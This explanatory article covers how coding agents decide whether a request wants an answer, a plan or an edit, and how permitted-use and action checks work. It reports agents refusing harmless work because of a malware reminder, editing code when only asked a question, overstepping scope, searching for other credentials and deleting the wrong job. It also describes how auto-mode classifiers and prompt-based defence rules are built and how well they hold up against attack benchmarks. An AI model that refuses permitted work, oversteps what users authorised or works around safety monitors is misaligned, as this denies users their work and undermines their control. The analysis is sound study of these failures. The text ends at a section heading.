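# How coding agents classify task intent, and what happens when they get it wrong

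## What a coding agent has to decide about a request

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands until it has carried out a request written in ordinary language. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. A programmer might ask such an agent to explain a function, plan a database migration, fix a bug or search for security holes, and these requests often use similar wording. The system therefore has to infer the task intent, meaning what the user wants done and for what purpose, from only the request and its context.

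An agent that reads too much into a request may delete files the user never mentioned, and a safeguard that is too suspicious may refuse to help a programmer who is repairing a login page. Companies try to reduce both kinds of error with written instructions, training and separate checking models. They adjust these from month to month, so an error rate means little unless it is reported with its date, the model and the data behind it.

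### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps Codex follows. The harness, which is the program around the model, first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request to run something, such as a shell command that lists a directory. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. That message may answer the request, report finished work or ask the user a question.

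Anthropic's developer documentation describes a session that begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". In the first step, the model runs the test suite and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source file and reruns the tests, which pass. It then reports the fix. Only the third step changes anything in the project. If the user had asked what files were in the folder, the session would have ended after one or two lookups.

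The agent's classification of a request shows up in the tool call that the model proposes next, and neither description of the loop includes a separate step for it. The classification can change partway through as new output comes in, so a session that began as reading can turn into editing without anyone deciding that it should.

### Three decisions about one request

Suppose a developer at a small online shop opens an agent in the shop's code repository and types, "Users keep getting locked out. Can you look at the password check?"

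The work-type decision sorts a request by the response it calls for, such as an answer, a plan or an edit. Taken literally, the developer has asked the agent only to look at the login problem. Many people who write that sentence expect the agent to fix the login page. Others want only a diagnosis, perhaps because a colleague owns the login code. If the agent only explains that the counter of failed attempts never resets after a successful login, users who wanted a fix have to ask again. If it edits the code, users who wanted a diagnosis find an unrequested change in one of the most sensitive files in the project.

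The agent also makes a permitted-use decision, classifying the request as benign, dual use or prohibited. Dual-use work is useful to both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), the safety document released with that coding model, divides such work by risk. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly help an attacker if misused. High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation techniques, vulnerability research by an agent and large-scale scanning, as long as nobody steals data, deploys malware or destroys anything. A third category above both, harmful actions, covers unauthorised or destructive acts against other people's systems, such as credential theft.

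The lockout request starts at the harmless end of that scale, but it could move. To reproduce the fault, the agent might write a script that submits forty wrong passwords in a row. This is a test if the script runs against the shop's test server, but changing only the address could turn it into a password-guessing attack on a stranger's website.

The last decision, the action check, is whether a single proposed command or tool call is within what the user authorised. Suppose the agent has found the faulty counter, then notices a database password in a configuration file, connects to the live customer database and clears the lockout flag on every account. The complaints would probably stop, but nobody asked for this, and some of those accounts may have locked because someone was trying to break in.

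Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a separate model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The post includes examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Another, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. Anthropic requires the user's authorisation even for actions related to the user's goal, and it instructs the classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than as permission to act.

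The answer to one of these decisions does not settle the others. A legitimate request that clearly calls for edits may still lead the agent to run a command the user would have forbidden. An attack on someone else's server remains prohibited even when the user has authorised every step.

### Where the decisions happen

The easiest place to put a decision is in the prompt's instructions. Some instructions come from the maker of the tool, in a system prompt that precedes every conversation, and others come from the user's settings or a file in the project. In Codex, according to Bolin, the harness adds a description of which files the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, then any instructions from the developer or the project, then the current folder and the type of shell. All of this except the folder and shell is general text that somebody wrote before the request arrived.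 A rule that questions should get answers and not edits therefore can't be tailored to the shop, the bug or the developer's tone, and it takes effect only through the model that reads it.

The trained model has more information about the work than any other part of the system: the message, the earlier turns, every file it has opened and the output of every command. In the lockout case, the evidence that the counter is broken is in the model's prompt and quite possibly nowhere else. How the model weighs that evidence depends on its training. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, is one of the documents the company uses in training them.

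Even this view has gaps. When a long session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, the harness replaces older turns with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, which could include "don't touch the live database." Nothing in Bolin's list routinely tells the model what the same account did last week, though companies can supply that information from outside. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a broader range of security work for accounts the company judges to be higher risk.

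A separate classifier receives only what its designers choose to give it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the one in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups such as file reads. The harness removes the results of those calls so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the decision. It also removes the agent's own prose, which Anthropic explains is to stop the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. As a result, if the agent proposes to delete job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got that name from a query or made it up. With the lockout request, it would receive the developer's sentence and the command that unlocks every account, but not the log lines that made the command seem reasonable.

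Designers can add context back where it matters. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026, the classifier also received the state of the repository before commands that might discard unsaved work. It also checked whether the destination of an upload was public or private, which can determine whether uploading code is routine or a leak.

Classifiers that look for misuse rather than overreach use different inputs. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex covered prompts, tool calls and outputs, and the company also kept a running risk tally for each account. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that use the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that when a company builds on OpenAI's models without sending a separate identifier for each end user, suspicious traffic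 may cause the whole organisation to lose access.

In auto mode, Anthropic lets ordinary edits inside the working folder skip the classifier, partly because version control makes them easy to inspect and undo. If the agent took "Can you look at the password check?" as an order and rewrote the file, the classifier, which has instructions to tell questions from orders, would never receive that edit. The decision about what type of work the user wanted would depend only on the model and its prompt. The classifier's default rules allow security-related code as part of a task but block an agent from disabling a test that guards authentication. Presumably, that block takes effect only when the change passes through a shell command or a commit.

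### Why intent has to be inferred

None of these components can observe what the developer is trying to achieve. Suppose the request is to raise the limit on failed logins from five to fifty. The change helps customers who forget their passwords, but it also gives someone guessing passwords ten times as many tries per account. The edited line is the same whoever asked for it, so reading it can't reveal their purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that may come from someone who plans to patch the vulnerabilities or from someone who plans to exploit them. A repository with a long history and a proper test suite makes maintenance more likely, but an attacker can copy a repository and type the same request, which is why OpenAI began checking users' identities as well as the content of their requests.

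Honest users cause a more ordinary problem by leaving things out of their requests. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on clarifying questions in software work, starts from the observation that real requests are often underspecified.

The agent can't tell from the lockout message whether to diagnose or repair the problem, which password check is at issue if the website and the phone app each have one, or whether it can access the live system.

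Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents do with such gaps. They built 69 tasks from everyday operations work, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. They wrote each task in 32 versions, keeping the files and tools the same but varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how exactly it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. They ran five pairings of agent and model, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, with no human confirming individual actions.

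In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, depending on the pairing, it touched the wrong object or did more than the task required. The share of all runs was lower, 27.0% to 46.3%, because the agents often stopped or asked. Most of the harm came from vague targets. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9% of the runs with an action were safe and correct, compared with only 8.6% for the vaguest references. Ji and colleagues made the instructions vague on purpose, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in everyday work, but they show that these agents often guessed when they could have asked.

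Users state limits even less often than targets. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) points out that users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer the boundary. In the paper's paired tests on Claude Code, the agent never overstepped when the prompt spelled out the authorised scope, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when only that passage was removed. The paper treats this mainly as a warning to people who design tests, because a test can't measure whether an agent infers the boundary if the prompt states it. For the developer with the lockout problem, it may also be worth adding a sentence about what to leave alone.

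### Counting the errors

A check that either flags a case or lets it through has four possible outcomes, two right and two wrong. The table gives invented counts for a classifier that screens 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Legitimate | 19 (false positives) | 931 (true negatives) | 950 |
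| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- False positive rate = false positives ÷ all legitimate cases = 19 ÷ 950 = 2%
- False negative rate = false negatives ÷ all harmful cases = 10 ÷ 50 = 20%
- Recall = true positives ÷ all harmful cases = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%
- Precision = true positives ÷ all flagged cases = 40 ÷ 59 ≈ 68%

Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%. People easily confuse precision with the false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that are flagged, which is only one in fifty here, and developers care about it because it affects their own requests. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are misuse, and it matters more to an analyst who has to review them. Here about a third of the flagged requests are legitimate, and that share would grow if misuse were rarer.

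What counts as an error depends on the decision. For permitted use, a false positive might be refusing to touch the login code or falling back to a less capable model. For the action check, a false positive might be blocking a harmless test run, and a false negative would be allowing a mass unlock of customer accounts. The work-type decision has more than two categories, so anyone measuring false positives and false negatives has to reduce it to two first, such as "wanted an edit" and "did not".

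Filling in the table also requires knowing which requests were harmful. Nobody can observe intent, so that label is a judgement. OpenAI had cybersecurity experts label the difficult examples for its monitor by hand, and acknowledges that experts may disagree in edge cases.

Published figures are also hard to compare because OpenAI gave recall and precision for that monitor, while Anthropic gives false positive and false negative rates for auto mode. Converting precision into a false positive rate requires knowing what share of the test cases was harmful. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and false negatives on separate sets of dangerous actions, only 52 of them real, so readers can't calculate precision in everyday use from its two rates.

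## Telling a question from a plan from an instruction to edit

Some tools classify the type of work in a separate step, before the agent sees the request. Others give the agent's own model written rules for classifying it, or let the user choose a mode.

### A separate classifier in Kiro

Amazon's coding tool Kiro, for example, classifies intent in a separate step. Glama, a directory of connectors for AI models, hosts an undated copy of the classifier's prompt. The prompt assigns a language model the role of "intent classifier" and includes the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message. The model must return only a JSON object, which is structured text that a program can read. The object gives the model's confidence in each of three categories, labelled chat, do and spec, as numbers that must sum to 1. The prompt's sample response has 0.0 for chat, 0.9 for do and 0.1 for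 spec.

"Do" is the default, and the model must choose it when in doubt. Its cues include a request to change code or run a command, an imperative sentence, and a sentence that starts with a base-form verb such as "write" or "create". A question mark at the end, an opening word such as "how" or "why", and a helping verb such as "can" or "should" also point to "do". A spec in Kiro is a set of formal documents covering requirements, design and tasks. "Spec" applies only when the request explicitly asks for one or refers to a task from an existing one.

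The table applies these cues to three requests. The confidences are illustrations, not recorded outputs.

| Request | Cues | Illustrative output |
|---|---|---|
| "Users keep getting locked out. Can you look at the password check?" | Helping verb, question mark | chat 0.05, do 0.93, spec 0.02 |
| "Plan how we would add two-factor login. Don't change anything yet." | Imperative, base-form verb, no mention of a spec | chat 0.03, do 0.85, spec 0.12 |
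| "Create a spec for the new lockout rules." | Explicit request for a spec, which outweighs the base-form verb | chat 0.00, do 0.04, spec 0.96 |

The first user may not want edits and the second has ruled them out, yet both requests are put in the same category as "Fix the syntax errors in this function." The classifier only determines whether Kiro should start its formal specification process. According to Kiro's documentation, "Smart Intent Detection" determines whether the user wants information or action. If the classifier ran as written, something else must have made that decision, presumably the agent's own model.

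The chat label is odd because the prompt lists and defines only two categories but calls for three numbers. An earlier version may have had a separate chat category, since the cues for "do" look like a list for commands combined with a list for questions. The user's message in Glama's copy is "Hi!", which fits neither definition, so the rule for doubtful cases would classify it as "do".

Making the confidences sum to 1 means the model can't raise one category's confidence without lowering another's, but it doesn't ensure that the model is right nine times out of ten when it reports 0.9. Checking that would take a large set of requests whose correct categories are known.

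### Rules in the agent's own prompt

Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line agent, has rules for this decision in its system prompt. The June 2025 version, which simonw copied in *System prompt for Gemini CLI*, instructed the agent to explain first when a user asks how to do something. That covers "how do I reset the counter?" but gives little help with "can you look at the password check?"

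*feat(core): overhaul system prompt for rigor, integrity, and intent alignment* (NTaylorMullen, 2026) added a broader rule to Gemini CLI's main code on 7 February 2026. The rule separates inquiries, which ask for analysis or advice, from directives, which ask for action. The agent must treat a request as an inquiry unless the user gives an explicit directive. After answering an inquiry, it must stop and wait, and it may take initiative only while carrying out a directive. With the lockout request, it should read the code and report that the counter never resets, without editing the file. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier gets a similar instruction about "can we fix this?"

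The change came with tests that check whether the agent leaves files untouched when a user asks it to inspect code for bugs, and edits them when the user asks for a fix. A reviewer who ran an early draft reported that the new tests did not pass three times out of three on Gemini 3.0, and that some older tests might have become less reliable. NTaylorMullen then added the default to inquiry and the "stop and wait" instruction, partly to stabilise the agent's behaviour. The discussion includes no later pass rate. The new prompt applied only to preview models, then the Gemini 3 family, so two people using the same version of Gemini CLI could have had different rules.

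*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) records another repair of this kind, a Gemini CLI change titled "Fix issue where Gemini CLI can make changes when simply asked a question". The study captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model, and traced changes in the four open-source agents to the developers' stated reasons. Of the 444 groups of changes with a stated reason, 150 were meant to change the model's behaviour.

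The study also shows how much other text surrounds the user's sentence. The latest release of each agent sent between 29,387 and 124,873 characters in its first request. The lockout request has 66 characters, about 0.2% of the shortest of these. Excluding tool descriptions, rules about which tasks to take on and how independently to work made up 5% to 17% of the instruction text in those releases. As Paixão and colleagues point out, length doesn't measure importance, and one short sentence about inquiries could matter more than pages about formatting.

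Other agents have rules that limit what they change after they have decided to edit. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents and found instructions not to do more than the user asked in six independently developed ones, including Claude Code and Mistral Vibe. Mistral's version includes "When fixing X, leave Y alone." Such a rule helps a developer who asks for a fix to login code and would otherwise get an unrequested tidy-up too. It helps much less when the developer wanted no fix, because it applies only after the agent has decided to edit.

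These rules also change between versions. The Codex prompt for GPT-5.2 included an instruction not to fix unrelated bugs, which OpenAI had removed by GPT-5.6. Barbaste and colleagues interpret this as a sign that newer models have learned the rule in training. That is plausible, but they compared source code and did not measure how the models behaved with and without the rule. They also found that Codex now fetches its prompts from OpenAI's servers, with a bundled copy as a backup, while old prompt files remain unused in the repository. A rule's presence in the repository therefore no longer proves that the current agent receives it.

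A project can add its own rules. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) quotes part of the prompt for Codex version 0.147.0, which explains how to treat instruction files named AGENTS.md.

 

An AGENTS.md file applies to every file in its folder and the folders below it. An AGENTS.md file deeper in the project takes precedence over one higher up, and direct instructions from the user take precedence over both. The online shop could put an AGENTS.md file in its login folder that requires a diagnosis before any edit. A developer who types "fix it" would still override that requirement. If the developer typed "can you look at it?" instead, the agent would have to decide whether that was a direct instruction to edit.

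Developers of the app framework Flutter follow a stricter process when they call Gemini CLI from their issue tracker. The agent first determines the goal, such as a bug fix or a new feature, and posts its plan as a checklist. If the request is ambiguous, the plan's only step should be to ask for clarification. The agent doesn't carry out the plan until a maintainer approves it in a comment.

### What each mistake costs

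Kiro's classifier and Gemini CLI have opposite defaults, although Kiro's "do" covers answers as well as edits. The better default depends on how the two possible mistakes compare.

A post on Google's developer forum, *How to stop Gemini 3 Pro from aggressively rewriting code without permission?*, describes Gemini editing code when the user wanted only an answer. The user was reviewing a large block of code they had requested, which was still a pending change. When they asked for an explanation of something in it, Gemini tried to edit the code again. Rejecting the new edit also discarded the pending block, so the user had to start over and pay for the same code twice. One complaint can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that undoing an unwanted edit can be expensive even when the tool has a reject button.

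The opposite mistake, answering or planning when the user wanted an edit, usually takes only one more message to fix. But if the user has left the agent running overnight, nobody is there to reply "yes, go ahead", and the agent can sit idle until morning.

A simple model of the trade-off has three variables: *p*, the probability that the user wants an edit; *U*, the harm from an unwanted edit; and *D*, the harm from the delay when the agent answers first but the user wanted an edit.

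- Expected cost of editing at once = (1 − *p*) × *U*
- Expected cost of answering first = *p* × *D*

Editing at once is better when *p* is greater than *U* ÷ (*U* + *D*). If an unwanted edit is four times as bad as the delay, the agent should be more than 80% sure that the user wants an edit before making one. If the delay is four times as bad, as it might be overnight, 20% is enough. These ratios are invented, but they suggest that one fixed default will be wrong for many users. Version control lowers *U* for an ordinary source file, but *U* is much higher for a live customer database.

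The same model supports answering first instead of asking "do you want me to fix this?" The user has to reply to that question every time, but if the agent gives a diagnosis and offers to make the fix, the user has to reply only if they want it. The diagnosis is useful either way. Clarifying questions make more sense when the missing fact would change the edit, such as which of two password checks is faulty.

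### Modes that the user chooses

With a mode, the user chooses the type of work before typing the request. According to Kiro's current documentation, a user can start a session in the Spec, Plan, Bug Fix or Quick Spec workflow, or pick none of them and get the default agent. Kiro's *Vibe vs Spec sessions* describes an earlier arrangement, in which the user chose between a conversational "vibe" session and a spec session. The two-factor login request from the table would fit the Plan workflow, whatever verb it began with.

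Kiro's *Plan mode* page, last updated on 10 October 2026, describes a mode in which the agent asks multiple-choice questions about the goal, reads the project and searches the web, then writes a list of tasks. The agent can't write files or run commands in this mode. When the user approves the plan, the agent leaves the mode and starts work automatically, although the older command-line version asks for one more confirmation. Kiro recommends the mode for tasks that take 15 to 60 minutes to implement.

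The boundary is slightly different in other tools. Gemini CLI's plan mode lets the agent read and search the project's files but not modify them, according to *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026). Barbaste and colleagues found that in Mistral Vibe's plan mode, the agent can write only the plan file, and that leaving the mode triggers a review request to the user. Aider, another open-source agent, has an "ask" format with its own prompt, alongside a dozen other formats.

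In Codex, a user can type a command to switch to read-only mode, which OpenAI recommends for chatting or planning without changes. The operating system enforces the limits on what Codex can write. In the "Auto" preset, Codex edits files and runs commands in the working folder without asking. If Codex mistakes a question for an instruction to edit, it can therefore change the project's files in Auto but not in read-only mode.

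Codex also has a plan mode. A revision to its prompt, *prompt (#9928)*, specifies that the user's intent, tone or imperative language does not end the mode. If the user asks for execution, the agent must treat that as a request to plan the execution. This rule makes the mode predictable, but it also builds in the second mistake, because a developer who forgets it's on and types "fix the counter" gets a plan for fixing the counter.

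A mode meant for asking questions prevents edits only if the tool enforces it. In a bug report titled *Cursor CLI in ask mode made changes*, a user running a March 2026 version of the coding tool Cursor switched from agent mode to ask mode and gave an instruction such as "Add a copyright notice." The agent changed the files anyway. A reply called this a known issue with some models and suggested typing "How would you add a copyright notice?" instead. That workaround still depends on how the model interprets the wording, which the user had switched modes to avoid.

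### Routers that choose a model

Some tools sort requests for a different purpose, to decide how capable a model each one needs. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Gemini CLI's router tries a series of strategies in order. Some handle special cases, such as an override or an unavailable model. Three use classifiers, one of which can run on a small model on the user's computer. If none of these applies, the router uses a default. In July 2026, it usually chose between a preview version of Gemini 3 or 3.1 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

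A question can take more work than an edit, but people tend to assume the opposite, so they easily confuse difficulty with work type. In the shop's repository, raising the limit on failed logins from five to fifty takes one small edit, while explaining why customers get locked out only on Monday mornings may require reading half the system. A router can correctly send the first request to a cheap model and the second to an expensive one without deciding whether either user wants an edit. If it misjudges the difficulty, the user pays too much or gets worse work, but the agent's permission to change files stays the same.

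### Whether agents notice missing information

Even when an agent knows the user wants an edit, the request may leave out information the agent needs. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether agents notice such gaps and whether asking about them helps. It started with 500 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent changes a Python project and automated tests check the result. Human annotators had already judged these reports complete enough to work from. GPT-4o then wrote a shorter version of each one, keeping the technical terms but dropping much of the detail.

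The agents then worked in three settings. In the "full" setting, they received the original report. In the "hidden" setting, they received the short version and could not ask questions. In the "interaction" setting, they received the short version and could question a simulated user. This user was another copy of GPT-4o that had been given the original report and told which files needed changes. If the answer was not in that material, the simulated user had to reply that it didn't have the information.

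For the main comparison, the prompt required the agents to ask questions, because they otherwise rarely did. All six models solved significantly more tasks with questions than without, with a relative gain of up to 74%, but none matched the success rate it had with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of that rate, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Asking questions didn't save effort either, as Claude Sonnet 4's average rose from 65 steps to 75.

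A second experiment tested whether the models could tell when to ask questions. Each agent received either the full or the short report, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, the moderate one told the agent to check carefully that it had everything it needed, and the strong one described questions as critical to success. A false positive is a question about the full report, and a false negative is a failure to ask about the short one. The table shows selected results.

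| Model | Prompt | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 0% | 81% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 24% | 9% | 84% |
| Deepseek-v2 | Neutral | 30% | 31% | 69% |
| Deepseek-v2 | Strong | 4% | 94% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% | 52% |
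| Qwen 3 Coder | All three | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, because it never asked, and Llama's was close to that because it asked about nearly everything. The wording change that helped Claude Sonnet 4 made Deepseek-v2 almost stop asking, so a prompt rule that works for one model can make another perform worse. That is a good reason to be cautious about copying a rule such as Gemini CLI's default to inquiry into a different agent, although that rule concerns a different decision.

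The models also differed in what they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask about what they couldn't find, averaging about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder averaged six, and both it and Deepseek-v2 asked about details they could have found in the code. Qwen sometimes searched for the file to change even after the simulated user had identified it. OpenAI has since added the explore-first approach to Codex's plan-mode prompt. The revision, titled *plan mode*, requires at least one search of the project before any question to the user and rules out questions that can be answered from the project.

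The experiment differs from everyday use in several ways. The short reports lacked the code snippets and error messages that real incomplete reports often contain, which probably made the gaps easier to notice. The simulated user answered patiently and knew more than many real users would. Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured detection only by questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that discovered a gap later got no credit. They also suspect that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps from its knowledge of these public projects. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the error rates should not be used as estimates for current agents. Every task called for an edit, so the results don't show how often an agent edits code when the user only has a question.

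*Asking What Matters*, a more recent paper, limits the agent to one round of clarification and measures how much each type of missing information affects task success. It then uses those measurements to train a model to ask about the details that matter most and that a user can provide. For the lockout request, asking which login page is failing could keep the agent from repairing the wrong one, while asking where the counter is defined would only send the developer to look it up.

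## Prompt rules about what the agent may help with

After an agent decides that the user wants an edit, it may still have to decide whether the edit is allowed. Companies often leave this second decision to the agent's model and write the policy into its prompt, much as Gemini CLI's developers wrote down the difference between an inquiry and a directive.

To follow a rule such as "refuse to improve malware", the model has to judge whether the code is malware and then refuse only if it is. The model can fail at either step. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's agents described a model that correctly judged their code to be harmless and refused to edit it anyway.

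### Where the rule goes

Rules about what the agent may help with usually go in the system prompt. Myzel394's *Claude Code System Instructions*, an unofficial copy of an early system prompt, includes a rule against writing or explaining code that "may be used maliciously" and another against working on files that "seem related to malware". Both rules are broad. An antivirus scanner is related to malware, and an attacker could misuse the script that submits forty wrong passwords to the shop's login page. The rule against explaining malicious code would also hinder a developer who finds a strange file on a server and wants to know what it does.

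The harness sends the system prompt to the model at every step, so the rule is still in the context when the agent opens its twentieth file. By then, a lot of other text separates the rule from the code it applies to.

Designers can put the rule next to the code instead. Claude Code used to attach a short reminder to the result of each file read, so the model received the instruction just before deciding what to do with that file. The drawback is that an agent reading thirty files to find the lockout bug receives thirty reminders, and the earlier copies normally stay in the prompt along with the files.

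A project's instruction file, called CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, can also supply context. The online shop could use it to state that it owns the login code and runs security tests only against its test server. The model can't treat this as proof, because an attacker could write the same thing.

### Claude Code's malware reminder

The reminder contained instructions to consider whether the file the model had just read was malware and not to improve the code, though the second instruction only made sense for malware. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, describes a report from Claude Code's public issue tracker in which a developer captured the model's breakdown of the text. The model had split it into two separate rules, one to check for malware and one not to modify any code. According to the blog, the reminder never explicitly limited the ban on edits to files found to be malware.

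Two simplified versions, neither in Anthropic's words, show the difference:

- "Consider whether this file is malware. You must refuse to improve the code."
- "If this file is malware, you must refuse to improve it."

Taken literally, the version without "if" prohibits every edit. Its phrase "the code" is also unclear, since it could mean malicious code, the current file or the whole project. Most people would still read both versions the same way, because a coding tool that refuses to improve any code would be useless.

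Another part of the prompt may have made the misreading easier. According to a third-party copy of a Claude Code system prompt on CodeDocs Vault, tool results may include system reminders in tags, and these tags "bear no direct relation" to the results in which they appear. That makes sense for a general notice that happens to arrive with a file, but when the notice is about that file, it removes a clue that "the code" means the code just above. Nobody seems to have tested whether this contributed to the refusals.

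#### What users reported

*Regression*, a Hacker News discussion from late April 2026, opens with a complaint from a developer who was using Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, to write code in a company repository. Each time the agent read a file, it spent time and tokens checking the file for malware. Even after confirming the file was harmless, it took the reminder as a ban on writing code and quit. The developer's company paid for every session that ended this way. The developer believed Anthropic had already fixed the problem once, after an earlier Hacker News discussion.

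Another user in the discussion told Claude that the code wasn't malware, and Claude agreed and stopped scanning the files. This fix is easy when someone is watching, but it doesn't help much when an agent works unattended. It may also fail with a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job, because the subagent works from its own prompt and may never receive the user's assurance. If that assurance is enough to end the check, someone writing malware can give it too.

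The blog also describes a report from a developer who recorded Claude Code's network traffic. The traffic contained 10,040 reminders for one user over 32 days, or about 314 a day. None of the files was malware, so the count can't show how well the reminder worked on real malware. If the model misread one reminder in a thousand, this user would have run into about ten wrongful refusals in that period.

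The same report estimated that the reminders used 5.3 million tokens a month, or roughly 530 tokens each, at a cost of about $133 a month. The estimate comes from one very heavy user, so it is a poor guide to what other people paid.

According to the blog, the reminder also included an instruction never to mention it to the user. A developer whose request failed would see a polite reference to "system rules" and might keep rewording a request that was already fine.

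#### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic (2026) lists the reminder's removal in Claude Code's changelog for 1 May. The company acknowledges in the entry that, "on legacy models", the reminder "could cause spurious refusals" and unnecessary comments that a file was not malware. Anthropic's release notes give the version as 2.1.126.

This confirms the general problem but doesn't show how often the reminder caused a refusal. It also contains no mention of Managed Agents, so it leaves open whether the hosted service changed on the same day.

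One complaint is hard to reconcile with the reference to legacy models because it concerns Opus 4.7, which had arrived in Claude Code only two weeks before the removal. Feedbagel's *User Experience with Claude Code Opus 4.7's Security Monitoring During Development* reposts the complaint, in which a user reported seeing a line such as "Own bug file — not malware" at the start of every task. The user also reported that the model refused to work on a parser for web pages on the grounds that the user was bypassing security measures. That reason is unrelated to malware, so the refusal may have come from the model's training or from a different rule.

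A commenter on Hacker News proposed a way to keep the check without its side effects. The harness would ask the model to assess the file and, if the file passed, rewind the conversation to the point before the question. The model would then continue without the instruction about refusing edits, or its own reasoning about malware, in the prompt. The harness would still have to run the check on every file.

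### Rules built from known attacks

Another commenter asked, "Analyze if it's malware how exactly?" *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) tested much more detailed rules. A language model writes a security document of up to 10,000 characters, and the whole document always goes into the agent's system prompt before the session starts. If the agent could choose when to load the rules, a malicious first request might persuade it not to.

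The paper compares two ways of writing these rules. For proactive rules, the writing model receives examples of known attacks and has to name a specific technical check that would have stopped each one. For reactive rules, an agent without the defence first receives the attacks. The writing model then examines the cases where the agent failed to refuse and explains what should have revealed the harmful intent. In both methods, the writing model merges the results into one document, a few at a time.

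The two methods produce different rules for the same attack, a script that reads a sensitive file and sends it to an outside address. The proactive document lists file locations, such as the system's password file and any folder of login keys, and flags code that reads a file and then uploads something. The reactive document describes the attack's aim, and treats any code that reads a sensitive file and transmits data as theft, even if the destination is the user's own computer, because the address is easy to change.

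Either document could cause trouble for the online shop. The proactive one also lists the folder where Linux systems usually keep their logs, and an agent might look there to find out why customers get locked out. The reactive one warns that a network tool built against a dummy address can still be reused for an attack, a description that fits the shop's password-testing script well.

#### How much protection the rules gave

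Wu and colleagues tested the documents on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests for coding agents. Its execution part covers 27 types of attack, with 30 cases of each type and four wordings of each case. They used half of the benchmark as examples for writing the rules and the other half for testing. The table shows averages across six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-Next and GPT-oss-120B. It also includes, for comparison, Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier from Meta that screens requests before they reach the agent.

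| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| One document for all 27 types, proactive | 43.6% | 28.1% |
| One document for all 27 types, reactive | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| One document per group of related types, proactive | 36.2% | 36.9% |
| One document per group of related types, reactive | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| One document per type, proactive | 14.5% | 48.6% |
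| One document per type, reactive | 10.1% | 56.7% |

The best results depend on knowing the type of attack before the session begins. The maker of a general coding tool doesn't know that, so the rows for all 27 types are the relevant ones. In those rows, the rules protected about as well as Llama Guard 3 without a second model, but about four in ten attacks still succeeded. The rules worked better on requests to write malware, where the proactive document for all types cut the average severity score from 3.37 to 0.58 on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 1.40 for Llama Guard 3.

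Specific wording seems to have mattered more than emphatic wording. Every document opened with an order, partly in capital letters, to refuse harmful requests completely. When Wu and colleagues removed that opening in a test on DeepSeek V3.2, the attack success rate changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Documents cut to 2,000 characters contained mostly general safety advice, which was enough for the model to recognise obvious requests for malware, but not harmful commands that resembled ordinary coding.

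#### How often the rules blocked ordinary work

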